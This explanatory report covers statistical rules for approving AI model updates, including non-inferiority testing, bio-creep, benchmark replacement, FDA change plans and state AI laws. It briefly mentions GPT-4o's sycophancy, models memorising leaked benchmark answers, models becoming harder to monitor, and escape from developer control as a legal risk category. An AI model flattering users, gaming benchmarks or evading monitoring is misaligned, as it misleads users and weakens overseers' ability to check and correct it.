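The no-detected-harm rule got worse because the researchers applied the usual correction for multiple tests, which lets more bad models through as the number of slices grows. A rule that requires every slice to show non-inferiority needs no such correction. A model with one bad slice passes only if that slice passes its own test, and the chance of that happening by luck is at most 5%, however many other slices there are.

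The simulation is a deliberately hard test of the rules, and its bad update was only 0.2 points over the margin, so releasing it would have done little more damage than releasing an acceptable one. The 20-point loss in the previous example is better evidence that the choice of rule can matter a lot.

Adding slices can make shown non-inferiority more likely to stop a good update. When every slice truly gained 1 point and had 512 test items, the update passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 items per slice, it passed nearly every time even with 32 slices. A developer that adds a slice should therefore be prepared to write enough test items for it.

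When a candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues keep the incumbent unchanged and end the attempt. The incumbent needs no new test because it is the baseline for comparison. If the developer repairs the candidate, it must be retested on new items or under a plan for repeated tests written in advance.

That restriction matters because repeated attempts can defeat any of these rules. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing, yet in 97.5% of trials at least one passed and was released. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer can also use separate data to choose one candidate and then test only that one, as the developer in the invented example did with its four variants.

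The researchers also tested the whole procedure on a real but tiny model that reads handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. In one experiment, they continued training on only the digits 0 to 4, and overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and new models and submitted the best blend to the gate. In another, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%, and again submitted a blend. The gate rejected all ten submissions from the two experiments, so the incumbent stayed in place.

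A candidate could hardly have passed the gate. There were only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points, and the cautious method allowed for an error of about 41 points, so a candidate would have had to score 38 points higher than an incumbent that was already right about 95% of the time. The researchers could have calculated this beforehand, and a developer should do so before committing to a test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that anyone can certify a language model this way on a realistic budget.

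### How many test items does this take?

For a comparison of two models on the same questions, a standard approximation gives the number of items:

items = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of items that flip ÷ (margin + true change)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a model at the edge of the margin to 5%. The 0.842 gives an acceptable model an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. In the 1,000-item example, 18% of the items flipped in one direction or the other. If there is no true difference and the margin is 2 points:

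6.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,800 items

Because the formula squares the margin, halving it requires four times as many items. If the candidate is truly better, fewer will do.

| Margin | Items if the models are equally good | Items if the candidate is 1 point better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,100 | 2,800 |
| 2 points | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 700 |
| 5 points | 450 | 310 |

Many current benchmarks are too small for a tight margin. At the same flip rate, 80% power requires a margin of about 4.7 points on a 500-item benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, and 7.5 points on the 200 Spanish items in the invented example. A developer that promises a 2-point margin on the Spanish items will reject most sound candidates unless it adds more items.

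The method in the digits experiment needs even more data because it makes no assumption about how many answers flip. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the method would need about 6,658 items per slice just to shrink the allowance for error to 3 points. They suggest that less cautious methods may help.

Requiring an update to pass several tests further raises the chance of rejecting a sound one. If a sound update has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 80% each, it is less than 11%, as Schultzberg and colleagues point out. The developer would then reject about nine out of ten sound updates and might conclude that the rule was useless.

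Schultzberg and colleagues propose dividing the permitted chance of wrongly rejecting an update among the tests. Each of ten tests then needs about 98% power for an 80% chance of passing them all. With a 2-point margin, that takes about 6,200 items per test instead of 2,800.

Real tests overlap, so the chance of passing all ten is usually higher than this. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 slices, a sound update passed 24% of the time when the slices were independent, but 96% of the time when their random errors were perfectly correlated. A developer can't rely on overlap to solve the problem, because tests with perfectly correlated errors also provide less information.

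The most practical way to save resources is to let only a few measures block an update. The developer can still report the other results with their error bars. It could set tight margins for the losses that would do the most damage, looser ones where mistakes are easy to fix, and none for benchmarks it includes only for comparison.

### A release gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a quality gate that used a fixed rule to promote, hold or roll back each build of a marketing assistant made up of several AI agents. The gate tested 38 builds over four weeks, before the assistant's public launch.

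| Measure | Needed to promote | Roll back if below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept in research conversations | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | 80% | 56% |

The 95th-percentile response time also had to stay under 15 seconds. The gate promoted builds that met every requirement and rejected those that fell below 70% of any target. The team held the remaining builds and decided on them by hand.

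The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two. The two it rolled back came from the first two runs, in which the assistant completed every task but gave sources for only 50% of the answers that needed them. Without the source requirement, both builds would have passed. An ordinary software test suite would also have missed the problem.

Some thresholds were loose. The assistant had completed 92% to 95% of tasks before the study, so a build could have lost more than 12 points and still been promoted. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would have gone to manual review instead of being rejected. All the thresholds were minimums, and none compared a build with the one it would replace.

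Maiorano also had two people judge 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on only 66.7% of the answers and the other on 63.3%, and for one of the two, that was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from speed, which the judges couldn't see in the text. But an AI judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

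The study is good evidence that a team can run such a gate routinely, but it covers one product and only two rejections, so it offers little evidence that the gate's decisions are correct. Because no build was ever held, it also can't show how a team behaves when it can approve a doubtful build.

### Objections to fixed rules

A fixed rule only catches the faults that someone thought to test for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for GPT-4o, so it couldn't have set a condition on the result. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measured a similar gap in a related field, the automatic repair of programs after software they depend on changes. A gate that tested repaired programs on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. The paper recommends having a separate model read the release notes and suggest unusual inputs, but on two sets of tasks this raised the share of good repairs that the gate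 rejected from about 1% to about 4%.

Better predictions can't close the gap yet, since Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably identifies the answers an update will break. But a developer without a fixed rule would miss the same faults. The objection is a reason to let people stop an update on other grounds as well. A plan could let any experienced tester pause an update briefly, and require a published reason only for overriding a failed condition. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* would also add past failures to a fixed set of tests that the company reruns whenever the model changes, so that it at least catches those faults if they recur.

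Developers may also train models to pass the gate, and even a private test leaks a little information each time a candidate passes or fails. Adding new questions and limiting the number of attempts both help. Maiorano's team kept adding questions to its test suite, which grew from 59 to 133. This made the suite harder to train for, but also made builds from different weeks harder to compare. The team could have solved this by running the old build on the new questions.

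Some training towards a gate is desirable. If a developer knows that a drop in the Spanish score will block the update, it has a reason to collect more Spanish training data. Such training becomes a problem when it raises the score without improving the service for Spanish speakers.

Delay is a more serious objection. Maiorano's gate took a median of about seven minutes, plus roughly six seconds for each extra test. At that speed, 2,800 items would take less than five hours, so running the test need not delay a release much. Writing good items takes longer, and rejecting a sound candidate can delay it by weeks. In *Alteron* (2026), preset thresholds flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons across three successive updates to text classifiers, and 11 of those regressions were serious enough to block a release. Some of those blocks may have been worth the delay, but we can't tell which from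 the count alone.

Delay does the most harm when the model already in use is dangerous. A developer shouldn't leave a serious security hole open for a month while it writes more Spanish test questions. The plan can include an emergency route, with a short list of tests that still apply, a named person who approves the release and a deadline for the full test. If an older version is sound, the developer can also go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

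A developer can defeat the system less visibly by setting loose margins. If it allows a loss of 10 points on every test, it can pass almost any update and truthfully say that it followed its rule. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their own thresholds by intuition, and warn that lenient thresholds can hide serious regressions while strict ones raise false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues advise basing the margin on what a loss would mean in use, not on how uncertain the candidate's results are. For a customer with 100,000 requests a month, a 2-point loss means 2,000 more mistakes. If each takes $5 of staff time to fix, a 2-point margin allows up to $10,000 a month in extra work, which the customer can compare with what it expects to gain. A margin in points can be misleading for rare but serious events. The incumbent in the invented example helps with 2% of harmful requests, so a 2-point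 margin would let that rate double.

If developers publish their margins (the largest score drops they will accept) before testing, customers can object while there is still time to change them. Customers should also ask which earlier model the new one is compared with, because a 2-point loss that is tolerable once can add up if each version is allowed to score 2 points lower than the last.

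## How can a series of acceptable updates end in a worse model?

Suppose a rule allows each update to score up to 1 point lower than the model it replaces. A model that starts at 80% can fall to 70% after ten updates without breaking the rule. A manager would probably have rejected a 10-point loss in a single update, but the rule doesn't require anyone to compare the tenth update with the original model.

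A series of accepted updates is more likely to make a model worse when the rule for accepting them requires less evidence. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a candidate that truly loses 1 point passes 95% of the time, so ten such candidates would all pass with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developer has to show non-inferiority, each of those candidates has only a 5% chance of passing.

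The stricter rule slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing, a candidate that loses half a point still passes about a third of the time. Twenty such updates would also lower the score by 10 points, and a developer would need to submit only about 60 candidates to get 20 approved.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. When a serious illness already has an effective drug, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers test whether a new drug is not much worse than the existing one. If drug B is not much worse than A, and C is not much worse than B, C may still be much worse than A.

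*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) reports that statisticians had raised this concern by 2003, and that worried members of Congress later prompted a government study of how the FDA, the US drug regulator, used such trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes a similar risk with heart valves and stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

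*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and ten against an already approved drug. Each new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect. In most settings, fewer than 1% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and the highest rate was 6.0%.

Bio-creep was more common when the drugs' effects changed over time. When the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the chain, up to 16.3% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and larger trials reduced this only to 10.2%. Chains that approved an ineffective drug tended to start with a trial that by chance overstated the original drug's effect, which made later drugs easier to approve.

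The low rates also depended on carrying uncertainty from earlier trials into later ones. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson treated the approved drug's estimated effect as exact, an ineffective drug was approved in as many as 48% of chains. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it treats the current model's old test score as exact.

A test that can't tell two treatments apart also makes bio-creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a new drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI grader that gives nearly every answer the same score creates the same problem, because it makes a worse model look as good as the current one.

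Evidence from real trials is less direct. Gladstone and Vach used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to calculate how likely each trial was to accept a treatment that was worse. The median was 56%, but they assumed that 69% of the new treatments were worse. This shows that many margins offered little protection, but not that patients' treatment got worse.

### Testing updates as a series

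Software is much easier to update than drugs, so a long chain of replacements can build up quickly. In 2019, the FDA proposed a one-time approval of a manufacturer's procedure for changing medical software, after which the manufacturer could release any update that passed it. Feng and colleagues studied what happens when a manufacturer repeatedly applies their acceptance rule, which requires an update to stay within a margin on every measure and improve at least one.

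They treat the updates as a series of hypothesis tests, where each candidate must be shown to be acceptable. A manufacturer could compare each candidate with the first approved model or with the current one, but neither policy limits how many mistakes accumulate.

Feng and colleagues therefore define two error rates for the whole series. One, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window, such as the last 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model, so gradual decline counts as an error.

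The other error rate allows more mistakes when the models are clearly improving:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals ÷ (1 + new milestones)

A milestone is an approved model that is at least as good as the previous milestone on every measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues call this a "benchmark", though it is a model rather than a test. They don't divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by alternating between two similar models. They also limit the ratio of falsely declared milestones.

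Policies that control these rates have a limited error allowance, which is 20% in the simulations. Testing a candidate at a 1% error rate uses 1 percentage point of the allowance until the test leaves the window. If the window never ended, the policy would eventually have almost no allowance left for new candidates. The ratio policy also adds 20 percentage points to its allowance for each milestone in the window.

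Both policies compare a candidate with earlier approved models, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. This order lets them use the full allowed error rate for each comparison, because an unacceptable candidate has to pass a comparison it should fail to be approved.

Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as having a disease or not, with a 5-point margin on each of two measures. The results below show sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the software detects. The first two columns of results are for the last approved model, and the other two are averages over the whole period.

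| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Ups and downs, final | More training data, average | Large improvements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with current model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Limit bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
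| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

In the gradual decline simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other. The losing measure alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. The policy that compared candidates only with the current model approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7.3 points, more than the margin allowed for any single update. The two policies with an error allowance approved only about one update each and lost about 1 point.

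Comparing every candidate with the first model worked well in that simulation but badly when models' performance first improved and then fluctuated. Once a model has improved from 70% to 80%, a candidate at 71% still looks like an improvement over the original. This policy approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points below the policy of comparing candidates with the current model.

The policies with an error allowance are slower to accept good updates. When candidates improved as training data accumulated, average sensitivity under these policies was 1.5 points lower than under a policy that compared candidates to the current model, and almost 10 points lower than when every update was approved. All the updating policies reached about the same final sensitivity, so patients were worse off mainly during the delay.

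The researchers designed the gradual decline to cause bio-creep and ran each simulation only 50 times, so the results show that the rule can fail but not how often it does in practice. Language models have generally improved much faster than the simulated ones, so a decline is more likely to go unnoticed in a narrow skill than in the overall score. In Xu and Wu's IFBench results, for example, each of the two updates from GPT-5.4 to Sol would fit within a 5-point margin, but Sol scored lower than GPT-5.4.

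### When the population changes

Those error limits assume that the patient population and data collection stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a patient population that changed over time, which sometimes made candidates that were worse on average look better for a while. The policy that limited the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original model would have given 77.3%.

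*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this by letting the software decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a doctor, with a fixed penalty each time. The system runs several approval strategies at once, ranging from approving every update to using no model at all. It gives more weight to strategies that have recently done well, and declines more often when none of the models is reliable.

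Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss from errors and referrals stays below the loss from referring every patient plus a chosen margin. The proof assumes that the population doesn't change too much from one round to the next. In four simulations, the version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy.

Refusing all updates isn't safe either. Feng trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings, then left it unchanged. Its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. A customer whose clients start asking different questions can also get worse results from the same language model.

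This method is hard to apply to a chatbot because it needs correct answers for a representative sample of current requests. It also controls only one average, so it could miss a decline for one group, such as Spanish speakers, and an individual update can still be bad.

### Reusing one test set

Feng and colleagues test each candidate only on data collected after the manufacturer proposes it. AI developers often test many successive models on the same questions, which can hide a decline even if the developers never train on those questions.

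A hypothetical model answers 70% of all possible questions correctly. Each update randomly breaks 5% of its answers and fixes another 5%, so no version is truly better. For each update, the developer builds ten variants and releases the one that scores highest on the same 1,000 questions.

The first winner will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The next update starts from that winner and keeps most of its lucky answers, so the overestimate grows. After ten updates, the model will score about 76% on the test but still get 70% of new questions right. If each update also lowered true accuracy by half a point, true accuracy would fall to 65%, but the test score would be about 71%, slightly higher than at the start.

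Real questions differ in difficulty and real updates aren't random, so the size of the effect will vary. But a developer that checks only the old test could conclude that nothing got worse.

### Replacing a benchmark

A developer may eventually have to abandon an old test, which breaks the comparison with earlier models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 programming problems.

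OpenAI had good reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem description didn't mention. The faulty problems made up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that couldn't guess those details might never score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

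Some models did seem to have memorized the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so leaked answers could account for much of that gain. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions from memory.

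The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence included leakage in its own model, and the faults were real regardless of motive.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the new benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the old one used only Python. A model could therefore score much lower on the new benchmark without getting worse.

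OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, and withdrew the company's recommendation of it. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A customer that followed OpenAI's advice would have had to change benchmarks twice, and could not have compared models across those changes without rerunning the older models.

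### Keeping track of the total loss

A fixed historical reference is the most direct protection against bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials. AI developers have an advantage because they can keep an old model and run it again on new questions. Customers usually lose access when a model is retired, so they should at least save its answers.

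The reference should move up after a clear improvement but not down after a loss, as Feng and colleagues' milestones do. Otherwise, a much-improved model could lose most of its gains and still look better than the original. The developer should confirm each milestone on new questions, because a lucky score could set the standard too high. Requiring new models to match the best past result on every measure could block nearly all updates, since perhaps no single earlier model achieved all those results.

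A developer could also limit the total loss across updates, for example by allowing a loss of 1 point per update but no more than 3 points below the last milestone. After three 1-point losses, the next update couldn't lose anything more. Such a limit would suit monitorability at OpenAI, whose models became harder to monitor from Sol to Astra and again in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would have to state the maximum decline and the baseline model.

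The developer should measure the total loss directly instead of adding up the results of individual updates. If ten tests use different questions and each has a standard error of 1 point, the sum of their results has a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 points. Running the first and last models on the same 1,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points, even if 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

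Fresh questions prevent the developer from gradually fitting its models to the test, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the incumbent and the historical reference have to answer them too. Writing questions for every update is expensive, so the developer could also keep a private set that it uses only once a year. Feng and colleagues suggest further research on setting data aside for repeated testing.

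When a developer replaces a benchmark, it can preserve the comparison by running several older models on the new one. In this invented example, a launch table might show only versions 3 and 4 on the new benchmark:

| Version | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 53% |
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 48% |
| 4 | Not tested | 52% |

Version 4 appears to be a 4-point improvement, but it is still 1 point worse than version 1. To find this out, the developer has to run the old models on the new benchmark. It can't convert their old scores, because the models that improved on the old benchmark got worse on the new one.

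If the old benchmark's only problem is faulty questions, the developer can remove them and rescore every model's saved answers. That would have fixed the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified but not the leaked solutions.

Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy for approving updates can't control errors forever without rejecting many good ones, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years. Companies often retire language models after about a year, so developers would need to review them more often and keep old versions available for comparison.

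## Who can require full reporting and a stopping rule today?

Feng and colleagues built their simulations around a 2019 proposal to let makers of medical software agree on future updates with the regulator in advance. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such agreements, called "predetermined change control plans", in December 2022, according to the agency's Federal Register notice. Each plan sets out which changes the manufacturer will make to a device, how it will test them and which results will stop them. The laws that cover general-purpose language models require much less.

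### How a change plan for medical software works

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it has an authorised plan, it can make the changes listed there without a new application. The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts, illustrated below with invented examples for a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans.

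| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the program on scans from new hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Release only if the tests show that neither the detection rate nor the rate of correctly cleared scans has fallen by more than 2 points |
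| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | The program may catch more blockages but raise more false alarms in older patients |

The stopping rule is in the protocol. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers give the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each planned change. They should also confirm that the update hasn't damaged parts of the device they didn't mean to change. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different sites.

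The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This limits bio-creep but gives less protection to gains made after the original version. If both comparisons allow a loss of 2 percentage points, a program whose detection rate has improved from 80% to 88% could still fall to 78% over five updates.

Congress added a related protection for devices that reach the market because they are equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer has to compare its device with the older one as it was before any updates made under a plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a new application. Otherwise, a rival could base its device on a version the FDA had never reviewed.

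When an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. It can repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file of test scans. That exception is reasonable, and an inspector can use the record to question a manufacturer that rechecks only its bad results.

A manufacturer that still wants to release the failed update will usually need a new application. If it releases the update without one, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell, and could have it seized.

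The guidance isn't binding. A manufacturer can propose another way to satisfy the law, or have no plan and apply for each significant change. But once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. The company therefore writes its own stopping rule, the regulator decides whether the rule is strict enough, and neither can quietly relax it after seeing the results.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients, which limited how much performance could drop in each subgroup.

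This approach suits a narrow product, because the changes have to be specific and stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives the example of a patient monitor whose maker could use a plan to retrain the software to raise fewer false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction. The approach would be a poor fit for the replacement of GPT-5.6 Sol by GPT-6 Astra, because the model has thousands of uses and changed in all of them at once. An insurer's claims system has one main use, so its owner could write such a plan, though no regulator would enforce it under these rules.

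### Few devices have a plan, and outsiders can't fully check them

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans had all four elements the researchers looked for in the public record: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. At least one element was therefore missing from the public record for about 12 of the 43 devices.

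Mentioning a protocol is easier than publishing the score an update has to reach, so outsiders could probably check fewer plans than the number that mention a protocol. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for updates, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found similar gaps. It scored the public documents for 34 devices on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of device performance or a preset trigger for retraining. For nine devices, the researchers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's database and the device's summary.

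The other 95% of manufacturers may apply to the FDA for each update or never change the model, so the low number of plans doesn't mean that they update their devices carelessly. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier is probably that a manufacturer has to foresee its own improvements. The scheme is also new, and 22 of the 34 radiology devices received clearance in 2025.

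Plans also do little about a device that gets worse without an update, for example because its patient population has changed. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation because manufacturers don't have to report it.

### What state laws require when a general-purpose model changes

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

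The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

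Ordinary losses of quality fall far below that threshold. A developer could publish a complete report under SB 53 without mentioning that its new model does worse at customer service in Spanish. The sycophancy in GPT-4o would probably have fallen below the threshold too. The report doesn't have to compare the new model with the previous version, and a developer can meet the requirement with the system card it already publishes.

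SB 53 also lets the developer decide which updates count as substantial, though the developer has to describe in its published safety framework how it decides. OpenAI could reasonably treat Astra as a new model, but a small update like the one to GPT-4o might not require a report.

The law gives some force to a stopping rule that a developer writes for itself. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model above a stated risk threshold, releasing one would break the law. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit". If it included a numerical limit in its framework, California could arguably enforce it, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the catastrophic risks the law covers.

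However, a developer can rewrite the framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. As the section is worded, the developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later. Customers and officials would eventually see both versions, which is better than an unwritten limit, but they would see them too late to affect the release.

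New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference for model updates is who checks the developer's work.

| Law | What triggers a report | Comparison with the incumbent | Mandatory outside audit | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Not required | None | Since January 2026 |
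| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Not part of the shared template | None | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Not among the listed contents | Yearly for large developers, from January 2028 | From January 2027 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

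Illinois will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, gives more details. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has followed its framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer can't use it to sue over a bad update.

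An audit like this could show whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by the same standard, but only if OpenAI had written that standard into its framework. The auditor would have no reason to check whether the new model's essays had got worse.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes an approach closer to the FDA's, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical ones. After a substantial modification, these systems need a new conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the Act's requirements. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act exempts changes that the provider defined in its first assessment and documented. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be. A vague one could cover almost any update, so the exemption's value as a stopping rule depends on how strictly assessors read it.

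An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and can follow a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Like the state laws, it is not mainly aimed at customers losing correct answers when a model is updated.

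### Company frameworks and embedded evaluators

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly have the same focus. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework constrained the company when Astra reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, but a drop in long-context reasoning wouldn't reach any such threshold. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update cover ordinary faults, including hallucination and personality problems, but outsiders can't enforce those promises.

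In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei made the commitment in an essay about controlling the pace of AI progress, so the evaluators will probably focus on dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

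Evaluators inside a company could help with selective reporting at little extra expense. They could see how many benchmarks the company ran, how many variants it tried and which results it left out of the launch table. They could then confirm that the published list of tests was complete, without revealing trade secrets or having to judge whether the regressions were acceptable. Whether this happens depends on what companies let evaluators see and publish.

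SB 53 won't settle who can require full reporting and a stopping rule, since it requires large developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used none could comply by saying so.

### What customers can do for themselves

Customers therefore have to find most ordinary regressions themselves. Their first protection is version pinning, or having their software request one exact version of a model. If it requests a general model name instead, the developer can point that name at a newer version, and the customer may notice only when something breaks.

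Pinning can only delay an update. As Xu and Wu point out, vendors retire models on published schedules, and customers then have to move to a successor or lose access. Pinning also fixes only the model's name, so changes to the servers can still affect the answers, as they may have done in Chishti and colleagues' trial.

Customers can use the time before retirement to run both models and save the old model's answers to a fixed set of their own tasks. Xu and Wu archived every response, so anyone can later score the answers by a different rule, even after the models are no longer available.

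A customer should include in its tests the routine work that its current model almost never gets wrong, in roughly the proportions in which that work occurs, because people would notice new errors there last. Xu and Wu, by contrast, left out benchmarks that the models nearly always got right.

The bill is often manageable. At the invented prices used earlier, $0.20 per task for the incumbent and $0.26 for the candidate, running 2,800 tasks once on each model would cost about $1,300, which is enough to judge an average with a 2-point margin if 18% of the answers flip. Running 200 tasks 50 times on each model to find which ones break would cost $4,600 and take only a few days at the speed of Xu and Wu's study. The expensive part is finding thousands of tasks with known correct answers, which a small company may not have.

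A good test still doesn't help much if the customer has no alternative. For example, a medical device might be built on a commercial language model, with an FDA plan that bars any update that loses more than 2 points. If the developer retires the model and its successor loses 4 points, the manufacturer can't keep the old model or install the new one under its plan. It has to find another model that passes, apply to the FDA again, or stop selling the device. The stopping rule protects patients in that case, but it keeps the product running only if someone has also secured access to the old model.

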